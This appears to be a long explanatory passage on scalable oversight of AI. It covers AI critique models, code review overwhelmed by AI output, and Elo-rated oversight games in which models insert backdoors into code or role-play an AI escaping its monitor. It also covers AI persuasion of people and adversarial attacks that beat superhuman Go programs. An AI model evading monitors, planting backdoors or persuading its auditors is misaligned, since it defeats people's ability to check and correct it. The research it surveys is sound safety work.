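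In a further test, CriticGPT looked for problems in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had called flawless. When it reported one, a person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. Without critiques, a second reviewer gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. This test had no answer key, so part of the difference may come from reviewers being swayed by the critiques.

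In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this danger. They told participants that GPT-4 was usually but not always right, then asked them to judge its answers. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with the model, which answered 75% of them correctly on its own. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. In the other study, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model. Both groups became more confident in its answers, including the wrong ones.

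Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. People probably send more messages about questions they find hard, so this doesn't show that the extra messages did harm. The participants might have outscored both the model and unassisted people just by answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy requires no skill at detecting errors, and it stops working once the model can correctly answer every question the person can.

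### When code arrives faster than people can read it

By 2026, some companies routinely used automated review, and the amount of code had itself become a problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer had set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it into the shared code.

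The company reached the goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level, and by the end about 90% of pull requests were labeled AI-authored. The number of developers also grew, so total volume grew 3.1 times. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer about doubled. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61.

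The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without commenting.

Together, these figures imply that the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by a factor of about 1.7, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Careful review seems to have stayed near a fixed amount per person, and most of the additional code did not receive it.

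Meanwhile, the usual measures of quality hardly changed. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues consider essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-authored change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

The figures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they can't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary. A more lenient review process will merge more bad code, so the merge rate partly measures leniency. Developers undo a change only after somebody has noticed a problem, and neither measure captures security holes nobody has found or code that will be hard to maintain in two years. Bug-fix requests per developer had grown 2.6 times by the end, compared with 1.8 times for all requests, but the researchers could not tell whether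 the bugs were old or new. Human reviewers may rarely have caught important problems, the automated reviewers may have caught them instead, or faults may be accumulating unseen. The company could distinguish these possibilities by having experts examine a random sample of silently approved changes with no time limit.

The company is also unusually favourable to AI and put no limit on its developers' use of the tools, but public projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people closed most open-source pull requests written jointly with AI without an explicit review. Contributors who did not own the code had their joint work approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. When people do review AI-generated code, they may take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through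 11.8% more rounds of review than code written by people. At He and colleagues' company, the number of rounds was the same, but AI-authored changes took about 20% longer from first human review to merging.

The systems worked faster than their overseers, and the company's reviewers could not read everything the systems produced. None of this requires a model that programs better than people, since a competent developer can read 61 changed lines.

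### Demand, capacity and achievement

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer terms for describing this situation in AI companies, where AI systems now do much of the work of building new AI systems. Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which depends on people's understanding as well as on staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually takes place. They define the oversight gap as

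oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

Capacity is not in the formula because organisations don't always use what they have. A company with enough skilled reviewers may still skip reviews to save money or time.

Automation can raise or lower each of these quantities. It increases demand if systems produce more work, make more errors or take part in higher-stakes decisions, and reduces demand if they make fewer errors than people. It could raise capacity by freeing researchers from routine work, leaving detailed logs and providing better monitoring tools. But it could lower capacity if companies employ fewer researchers, or if those who remain lose the detailed knowledge they got from writing the code themselves.

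In He and colleagues' data, capacity rose as the number of reviewers grew and automated tools arrived, while the share of work that people examined fell. However, nobody measured demand. If AI-written code had become much more reliable, each change might have needed less review, and the gap could have stayed the same. Chan and colleagues discuss only changes in demand, because people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. The formula therefore helps organise evidence, but nobody can yet quantify the gap.

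They do propose measurements for its parts. To estimate capacity, a company could instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments in a test environment and count how often its safeguards catch the attempt. To track what oversight achieves, it could record how many defects later turn up in AI-generated work, grouped by how closely people reviewed it. Reviewers probably look hardest at the riskiest changes, so the company would need to assign some reviews at random to make the comparison fair.

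*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, October 2026) proposes testing the overseers' understanding instead of the work. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output threatens to overwhelm human oversight long before the work becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They point out that Anthropic counts Claude as leading a piece of research if a person supervises it and approves the result, whether or not that person understands it.

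In a comprehension audit, independent auditors select a piece of research or engineering, which could be as small as one completed experiment or as large as the output of hundreds of AI agents running at once. They study it and then question the people responsible, who have to explain it without help from AI, much like a student defending a thesis. Between them, those people must deeply understand the design, how the implementation behaves, and the process that produced it. They must also know the main findings well, but don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does if nobody in the field can. If they fail, work on that contribution stops, along with any release that depends on it, until they can show that they understand it. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's permission to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases.

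Because auditors would examine only a sample, the cost could stay modest even if output kept growing. Staff who don't know which project will be audited have a reason to understand all of them. Bodkin and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. No AI company has adopted the audits, however, and a person who can explain a design may still have missed a single malicious line in it. The audits would also slow development to the pace at which people can understand it. The three researchers intend this, but a company racing a competitor would have a strong reason to lower the pass mark.

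### What would more time cure?

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research argues that time and cost are central to scalable oversight. He focuses on the case in which people could understand any single action of an AI system if they investigated it for long enough, but don't have the time or money to investigate every action. He considers this case more central than the one people usually picture, in which no human could understand the system's actions. On this view, the purpose of scalable oversight is to get better judgements for the same cost, or equally good ones for less.

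The amount of human labour a project spends on each action determines how subtle a problem its reviewers can find. With 1,000 hours available, it could collect 60,000 one-minute judgements or 1,000 one-hour judgements. Shlegeris suggests that if larger models learn more from each example, the smaller set of careful judgements may be better for training. Researchers could then judge a few examples themselves, with considerable work, instead of being unable to judge any.

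He also distinguishes throughput, the number of judgements a process can deliver, from latency, the time each one takes to arrive. Hiring ten times as many reviewers increases throughput tenfold, but if each review still takes two days, an AI agent still waits two days for permission to continue. Faster checks can help with both, as when a program verifies a formal proof.

Shlegeris concedes that some actions are so subtle that checking one would take more resources than the whole project. For these, it makes no practical difference whether people could never understand them or just lack the resources to do so. He thinks such actions are unlikely from the first highly consequential AI systems, which he doesn't expect to be much smarter than people.

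The experiments allow a partial test of his view. Extra time would probably have prevented most of the failures on Wen and colleagues' stories, since a reader who finishes the story can see that a quotation is invented. It would have helped less with the programs, because the students also had to think of a test that would expose the fault. Some of OpenAI's contractors did not know a particular library, which they could have learned in days but not in another ten minutes. The non-specialists who did badly on the GPQA science questions lacked years of training, which no project would provide for the sake of one question.

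Recchia and colleagues' participants fit the argument less well, because extra time made them surer of wrong answers. They needed a different procedure, such as considering the case for both sides, and even that helped only when the model was wrong. The debate about the 600-digit number falls under Shlegeris's concession, because a reviewer could in principle find the false claim with more time, but would need an impractical amount of it.

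Reviewing less code can also make later reviews slower. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new library with AI assistance understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code. If reviewers at a company like the one He and colleagues studied stop reading most of the code, a change that once took them half an hour to check may later take half a day, because they first have to learn how the surrounding program works. Hiring more reviewers then helps only if the company also gives them time to learn the program.

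Shlegeris suggests studying how the quality of oversight changes with the resources spent on it. Wen and colleagues set only one time limit for each task, so their results can't show how accuracy changes with time. An experiment could give similar groups of reviewers three minutes, thirty minutes or five hours to check the same work. If accuracy kept rising towards that of the answer key, the reviewers had mainly lacked time. If it levelled off well below that, they lacked knowledge, skill or a better procedure, and adding more reviewers like them would leave the same mistakes uncaught.

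## Oversight games scored by Elo rating: strategic ability as the gap

Extra time helps a reviewer less if the system has planned for the review. For example, if an embezzler keeps false invoices out of an auditor's sample, the auditor won't find them by studying that sample for longer. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this kind of strategic ability in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* by having language models play games against each other. One model, called Guard, plays the overseer, and another, called Houdini, tries to defeat the oversight.

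The researchers fitted a trend to the results of existing models to see how an overseer's chances of winning change as its opponents become more capable. They then used the trend to estimate those chances against much stronger models.

### Two ratings for every model

In each game, the models play both roles, and the researchers fit Elo ratings to the results. Each model gets one rating as overseer and another as opponent, because a model that is good at catching lies may be bad at telling them. If the overseer's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer's chance of winning is

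p = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(E<sub>H</sub> − E<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>)

An overseer has a 50% chance of winning if the ratings are equal, and a chance of 1/(1 + 10), or 9.1%, if it is 400 points behind. Only the difference matters, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change these chances.

These ratings depend on the rules as well as the players. If a game is easy for overseers, the overseer ratings are all higher than the opponent ratings, whichever models are playing.

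The researchers then plot both ratings against general ability. To measure general ability, they use the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, which comes from visitors' votes. They expect a curve made of three straight pieces. If *g* is a model's general rating, its rating *E* in one role of one game is

- E = E<sub>1</sub> if g ≤ g<sub>1</sub>
- E = E<sub>1</sub> + α(g − g<sub>1</sub>) if g<sub>1</sub> < g < g<sub>2</sub>
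- E = E<sub>2</sub> if g ≥ g<sub>2</sub>

Below *g*<sub>1</sub>, a model cannot really play the game, so a little more general ability makes no difference. Above *g*<sub>2</sub>, it plays as well as the game allows. Between *g*<sub>1</sub> and *g*<sub>2</sub>, the slope α is the number of points a model gains in the game for each extra point of general ability.

Engels and colleagues first tested this shape on a counting game. Two players take turns saying between one and four consecutive numbers, starting from 1, and whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win, however capable the opponent, by stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16, because the opponent can never get from one of these numbers to the next in a single turn. The researchers had each model write a program to play. Weak models' programs often broke the rules, while the strongest models' programs used the winning strategy, and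 the ratings levelled off at both ends as predicted.

### Four games

In Mafia, a party game, one opponent hides among five overseers. Each night it secretly eliminates a player, and each day the survivors talk for three rounds and vote to eliminate someone. The overseers win if they vote out the opponent, and the opponent wins if only one overseer is left. Both sides' Elo ratings rose roughly linearly with general ability, but the overseers' rose more steeply.

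In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers over three rounds and the overseer judges who is right. The main results come from 20 questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. Judges with higher general ability did better, while the debaters' ability made little difference. The pattern was similar on two other sets of 20 questions, although one was noisy. On a fourth set, neither rating changed much. Stronger judges may have done better partly because they were likely to know more of the answers before the debate.

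In Backdoor Code, the opponent alters a program so that it still passes its existing tests but gives a different output on one input the opponent specifies. The overseer reads the altered program and decides whether it contains a hidden fault. The opponents' ratings rose steeply with general ability, while the overseers' ratings hardly rose. But the opponents started from much lower ratings, and even the strongest won no more than about half of their games against the weakest overseers.

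The researchers found that the slope was steep because models with higher general ability more often produced an alteration that worked at all. When an alteration did work, a given overseer was no more likely to miss it if it came from a stronger model. On the opponent's side, then, the game mostly measured programming skill rather than skill at deception.

Wargames is a role-play set at a fictional company that is close to building human-level AI. The opponent plays the company's AI, which tries to escape, and the overseer plays the system that monitors it. In each of five turns, both players send a list of planned actions to a narrator, always Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which writes what happens next. After the last turn, the narrator decides whether the AI escaped. Overseers' ratings rose with general ability and opponents' ratings stayed mostly level, though the AI escaped in a large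 share of games.

The result of a wargame depends on what the narrator treats as plausible. The narrator's stories reused some elements, such as a scientist called Dr. Anya Sharma, who appeared in about 12% of them. Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out, and they draw no conclusion from the high escape rate.

| Game | Overseer's rating as general ability rises | Opponent's rating as general ability rises |
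|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises, more steeply than the opponent's | rises |
| Debate | rises | roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | nearly flat, from a high start | rises steeply, from a low start |
| Wargames | rises | mostly flat |

### When intermediate overseers help

Engels and colleagues use these curves to study what they call nested scalable oversight. A trusted weak model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model oversees the next, and so on up to the system that people want to supervise. Each step crosses a smaller gap than direct oversight of the final system would, but every step has to succeed, so the overall probability of success is the product of the probabilities at each step.

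Suppose the target is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, both slopes are 1, and neither role has an advantage between equally capable models. The overseer is then 400 points behind in the game and wins 9.1% of the time. Adding an intermediate overseer halfway up divides the gap into two steps of 200 points. The chance of success is 24% at each step, but 5.8% for both. With four steps of 100 points, the chance of succeeding at all of them is 1.7%, so adding overseers lowers the overall chance of success in this case.

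They can help if the game favours the overseer. Suppose an overseer is rated 400 points above an opponent of equal general ability, with both slopes still at 1. Against a target 400 points more capable, this head start and the gap cancel out, and a single step succeeds half the time. With one intermediate, the overseer is 200 points ahead at each step and wins 76% of the time, or 58% for both steps. The benefit is greater over a wider gap:

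| Overseer's head start at equal ability | General gap | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 9.1% | 9.1% (one step) |
| 400 | 400 | 50% | 58% (two steps) |
| 400 | 1,000 | 3.1% | 25% (five steps) |

Engels and colleagues find that, with slopes of 1, a single step is best whenever the game is even or favours the opponent. When the game strongly favours the overseer, the best number of steps is close to the general gap divided by 174, or about nine for a gap of 1,500 points. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, where overseers gain more from general ability than opponents do, the best number of steps increases with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps. Beyond that range, the opponents' steeper slope gives them the advantage, and a single step is best again.

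The calculation assumes that once an overseer has won its game against a model, that model can be trusted to oversee the next one. None of the games tests this assumption. A judge can pick the right side in a debate without making either debater fit to judge a stronger one. Intermediate models did help in OpenAI's chess experiment, but there each model was trained on labels from the one before it.

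Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If the two 24% steps in the first example always succeeded together, the chain would work 24% of the time instead of 5.8%. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that real steps may depend on each other, which could make errors compound or shrink.

### Success rates at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues estimate success rates from 9.8% in Wargames to 51.4% in Debate for a target 400 Elo points above the first overseer, using the best number of steps for each game. Another version of the paper puts Debate at 51.7%, Mafia at 13.5%, Backdoor Code at 10.0% and Wargames at 9.4%. Wargames has the lowest rate despite its favourable slopes because the opponents won so often to begin with.

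The models' Chatbot Arena ratings, however, ran from 1103 to 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the data. They also depend on neither side reaching a plateau as the gap widens. In Backdoor Code, even the weakest overseers won about half their games against the strongest opponents, so the 10% estimate describes a much worse situation than any the researchers observed.

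The result for Debate also looks better than it is. A judge who guessed would be right half the time, so a rate of 51% in one debate would be almost worthless. If the rate is for a chain of two debates, each judge is right about 72% of the time, which is modestly better than guessing.

These success rates are for a single attempt, but developers would have to oversee one system after another. If each attempt fails with probability *c*, the chance that *k* attempts all succeed is (1 − *c*)<sup>*k*</sup>. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance drops to one half after 69 attempts. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite the US requirement that civilian aircraft have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours. They present their work as a first step towards such numbers and leave open whether nested oversight would work in practice.

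### What a popularity rating measures

All these estimates rely on Chatbot Arena to measure general ability. A gap of 400 points there means that visitors would prefer the higher-rated model's reply about ten times out of eleven, but they may prefer it for its tone, length or confidence. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model with rewards based on such votes, it became better at winning people's approval but no more accurate. In the counting game, some models' results did not match their Arena ratings, and Engels and colleagues suspect that these models were better at pleasing visitors than at reasoning.

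Developers can also raise a rating without improving the model. Import AI (2025), a newsletter by Jack Clark, described research which found that Meta privately tested as many as 27 models on Chatbot Arena in a single month before releasing Llama 4. The researchers wanted the site to stop developers from withdrawing scores after submission. If 27 equally good models each receive a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. A developer that published only that score would appear, through luck alone, to have improved its model.

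Even an accurate rating would reduce a model's uneven abilities to one number. Suppose one model writes excellent prose and mediocre code, another does the reverse, and visitors like them equally. They would have the same general rating, but the first would be a poor overseer in Backdoor Code and perhaps a good one in Mafia. The fitted line describes how models do on average at a given rating, but a company choosing an overseer needs to know how a particular model would do at a particular task. It could find that out more directly by testing the model on that task.

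A further problem is that human overseers have no Chatbot Arena rating. Researchers could give people one by having them write replies for visitors to compare, but the rating would be weak evidence of whether they can find a fault in a program. For now, nobody can say whether a given system is 400 points above its human overseers, 40 points above them, or below them. Measuring the gap by compute caused the same difficulty in the weak-to-strong experiments.

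The games also provide little evidence about people, because all the players were language models prompted to deceive or to detect deception. Engels and colleagues note that models trained to deceive might be more dangerous than models merely told to. Human overseers might also notice different things than model overseers do. Most of the successful alterations in Backdoor Code were simple conditions that, according to the researchers, a human reviewer would typically find obvious. An overseer model that missed them was therefore weaker than a person in at least this respect, whatever its general rating.

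### Persuasion, tested on people

Researchers have measured one strategic ability, persuasion, directly against people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a leading AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and participants did not know which. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

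The researchers tried hard to find people who could match the models. Besides a random group of laypeople, they recruited the top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited elite debaters, all of whom had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition and four of whom were world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions that everyone argued for and spent about eight paid hours researching them. Another group, canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers. The best persuaders in each of these expert groups won prizes of up to £1,000.

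| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement, compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals extend about 1.5 points either side of each lead, so chance does not explain any of the leads. The researchers also estimated each person's effect separately. The highest estimate among the 275 laypeople and debaters was four points below the AI average. Adding the canvassers to the analysis did not change the conclusion.

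Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their effect rose by only one point, which could have been chance. They still trailed the AI in that study by 4.1 points.

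The debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the AI had written 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it lost its lead and did exactly as well as the coached debaters, with a margin of error of less than two points either way. Its conversations now contained about 12 checkable claims instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted how far participants changed their minds, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

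The AI's lead therefore seems to have come mainly from speed. At human speed it could match the best-prepared debaters, which takes considerable skill, but it could not beat them. The experiment also created some of the speed gap by stopping people from pasting in prepared text or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaigner could do.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

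When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

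Hackenburg presented some of these results in a 2026 talk, *Can AI Out-Argue a World Champion?: The Science of Superhuman Persuasion*. The AI outperformed every group the researchers recruited in text conversations between strangers, so "superhuman" fits that setting. They did not test salespeople, politicians or friends of the participants. Someone the participant knows, speaking aloud and with a reputation to lose, might be more persuasive than a stranger typing.

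### A judge who can check

Hackenburg and colleagues mention the danger that a misaligned AI system might use persuasion to influence the people who audit it. Unlike auditors, however, their participants were giving an opinion on a policy, a question with no answer key, and had no particular reason to check what their partner told them. No one argued the other side. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up.

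This resembles consultancy in Khan and colleagues' debate experiments, but without the verified quotations. In those experiments, more persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. In Engels and colleagues' version of Debate, more capable debaters had little effect on the judge. A persuasive model may therefore do less harm when an equally persuasive opponent can point out its mistakes and the judge has some way to check who is right.

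Checking takes time, though, and the AI's persuasive advantage came from how much it wrote. In a typical 14-minute conversation, 37 claims amount to one every 23 seconds. Few auditors could look up a claim that quickly, even with the evidence open. They could demand shorter answers, as the debate experiments did. When a similar limit slowed the AI down, however, it lost its lead over people but still shifted opinions by nearly ten points. An auditor who couldn't check a short message might be misled by it too.

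## Go and chess programs: systems that beat every human

The strongest chess and Go programs have long been better at these games than any human. Their match record, which few people dispute, is the basis for calling them "superhuman." The rules of chess and Go determine who wins regardless of what anyone believes, whereas a persuasive AI system succeeds by changing what its judge believes.

### A score without a judge

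Cotra left AlphaGo Zero out of her proposal because its training needed no human judge. She thought it probably made moves that top players couldn't reliably recognise as good. If people had trained it by rating its moves, they would have marked down some of the best ones.

AlphaGo Zero started with random play, without human games or ratings. Its neural network proposed moves and estimated the chance of winning, and a search procedure used both to look further ahead. Training then adjusted the network to propose the moves the search had chosen and to predict who would win. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, the program surpassed the original AlphaGo after 36 hours. During training, it rediscovered standard corner sequences and found strategies outside traditional Go knowledge.

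This kind of training rewards a move that leads to a win, even if no human understands it. But Cotra acknowledged that a program trained this way might develop the wrong goals at a large enough scale.

### When the graders fall behind

The match record also provides a way to measure programs that play too well for human experts to grade reliably. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, imagines somebody in 1970 who wants to track the progress of chess programs. Grandmasters could grade the programs' moves, and for decades their grades would have ranked the programs correctly. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, because the moves grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. A decade later, all the programs were better than the best players, and a low grade could just as easily have been the grandmaster's mistake as the program's.

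A grandmaster can't learn much about how strong an engine is by playing against it. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 400 points below an opponent loses about 91% of games, ignoring draws, and a player rated 1,000 points below loses 99.7%, so ten straight losses would be unsurprising with either gap. Engines of similar strength win some games against each other and lose others, so their results show how far apart they are. Testers can start with engines that people can still beat, match them against slightly stronger ones, and add up the rating differences at each step. Manheim notes that we know from such matches that engines did not pull far ahead of the best humans until about ten years after Deep Blue.

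Medicine has no equivalent of Go and chess matches. In one of his examples, a program finds a cancer on a scan that looks clean to every radiologist. If the radiologists' verdict is the answer key, the program's correct answer is marked wrong. The tumour may be visible a year later, but someone would have to go back and check. Treatment recommendations are even harder to check. If the program recommends a drug that doctors consider unsuitable, they will probably not prescribe it, and nobody will learn whether it would have worked.

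A clinical trial could be almost as good a test as a match. Researchers would assign some patients to the program's plan and others to the doctors', then compare how many recovered in each group. But the trial might take years, and patients would have to accept treatment their doctors believed was wrong. Some other fields have a partial substitute for a match. People can check a proof line by line even if no human could have found it, and accident counts show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, which is Manheim's own example. Those cars obey the speed limit, though, so the counts can't show whether they would be safer at much higher speeds.

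### A weak player that beats KataGo

Adding up rating differences assumes that if one player usually beats a second, and the second usually beats a third, then the first will beat the third. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes a case where this assumption fails badly.

They targeted KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns by playing itself much as AlphaGo Zero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against fixed copies of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

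An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. This worked only when KataGo searched very little, and a simple rule about when to pass prevented it. The researchers then trained against the patched program, and the new adversary found a weakness in KataGo's play.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into surrounding a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as any amateur would, but it doesn't detect the danger. Its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the ring is lost.

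KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move, a number called visits. Wang and colleagues estimate its rating at about 4500 with 512 visits, compared with 3845 for the best human. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the adversary. With ten million visits, which would take more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

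The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. It beats KataGo, and KataGo beats human amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, so no single list of ratings can describe all three. Under the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo and even further above the world's best human.

People can use the trick without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would almost guarantee a win for a human professional. Other people have since used ring attacks against several other leading programs.

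Enthusiasts and professionals had practised with KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, none had exploited this weakness, even though an amateur can understand it once someone points it out.

### Average strength, worst-case strength

A match record measures a program's average strength, which is how well it does against the opponents it normally meets. Worst-case strength is how well the program does against the opponent best suited to beating it. KataGo was superhuman only in average strength, which is nearly always what "superhuman" means in descriptions of game-playing programs.

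In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried to improve worst-case performance with three defences. They trained new adversaries against each defence, usually by training old ones further. The table gives the results of ring attacks, and its first two rows are from Wang and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Games the adversary won (%) |
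|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 4,096 | 75 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| Version from nine rounds of attack and defence | 4,096 | 59 |
| Version from nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42 |
| Program with a different kind of network | 65,536 | 78 |

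KataGo's developer introduced the first defence in December 2022, when he began starting a small share of the program's practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it beat KataGo with larger, oblong rings. Another adversary learned to make KataGo give away two stones for no reason, without using a ring. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, though the trick worked less well when KataGo searched more.

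For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo. Each new version of KataGo learned to beat the adversaries it had trained against, given a modest amount of search, but after nine rounds KataGo still lost to the next adversary. The defence also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play, and the 2022 version beat it in 66% of games. The defence did help in some cases, as a new adversary trained without access to the intermediate versions won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

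The third defence replaced the convolutional network used by KataGo and its rivals. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of points, so they might not reliably connect all the parts of a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but was vulnerable to the same attack.

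They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only itself may develop habits that no opponent tests. If so, the exact training signal that Cotra contrasted with human judgement is also limited. The rules correctly score every game that is played, but they can't correct mistakes in positions that never come up.

These results don't show that the weakness is permanent. They cover KataGo versions only up to May 2024, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computation. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find varied attacks might make this kind of defence work.

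Changing the starting position can expose a weakness in a strong chess program, even without an opponent trying to exploit it. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a chess network that chooses moves without searching ahead. In standard chess, its rating is 2750, near the level of the best humans. In Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the pieces behind the pawns, it drops towards amateur level. The rules for moving the pieces are the same, but the network can no longer rely on familiar positions.

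### When should a weaker player step in?

The ring attack is an odd case for oversight because, for a few moves, an amateur's judgement is better than KataGo's. An amateur who took over for those moves would save the game, but one who took over at random points would nearly always make KataGo's position worse.

Tseng and colleagues call a system human-robust if an all-knowing observer could never find a moment when a person of ordinary skill, given control, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The person doesn't need to understand the system's other moves. None of the Go programs they tested met this standard.

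Real overseers have no such observer, so they would have to notice for themselves when a far better system is making a mistake. KataGo's own confidence would have misled them. In chess, one group of researchers has tried to reduce this difficulty by teaching people what the program has learned, and another by looking for mistakes that a person can prove without knowing the right answer.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

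AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess by playing itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched its network for chess concepts, which they represented as patterns in the network's internal calculations. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and it contained something missing from human games. They illustrated each concept with chess positions and AlphaZero's solutions.

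Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the study. They first solved some of the positions unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts. All four did better in the last phase than in the first.

This is encouraging because it suggests that people can learn some of what AlphaZero has learned and they don't yet know. An overseer who had learned such a concept could judge more of the program's moves. But the evidence is thin. If each player's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all four would have risen one time in sixteen. All four also studied the solutions, so there was no comparison group that practised without them. In the journal version, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025) call the human study preliminary and describe the result as a proof of concept.

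The scoring matters more for oversight, because an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The grandmasters could follow a solution and try out the opponent's replies, but the study measured how well they had learned to agree with the program. A player who had learned one of AlphaZero's errors would also have scored higher. In chess, researchers could check for this by having a different, stronger engine judge the moves or by playing the positions out. In a field without either check, it would be hard to tell whether a superhuman system had taught people something correct or a persuasive mistake.

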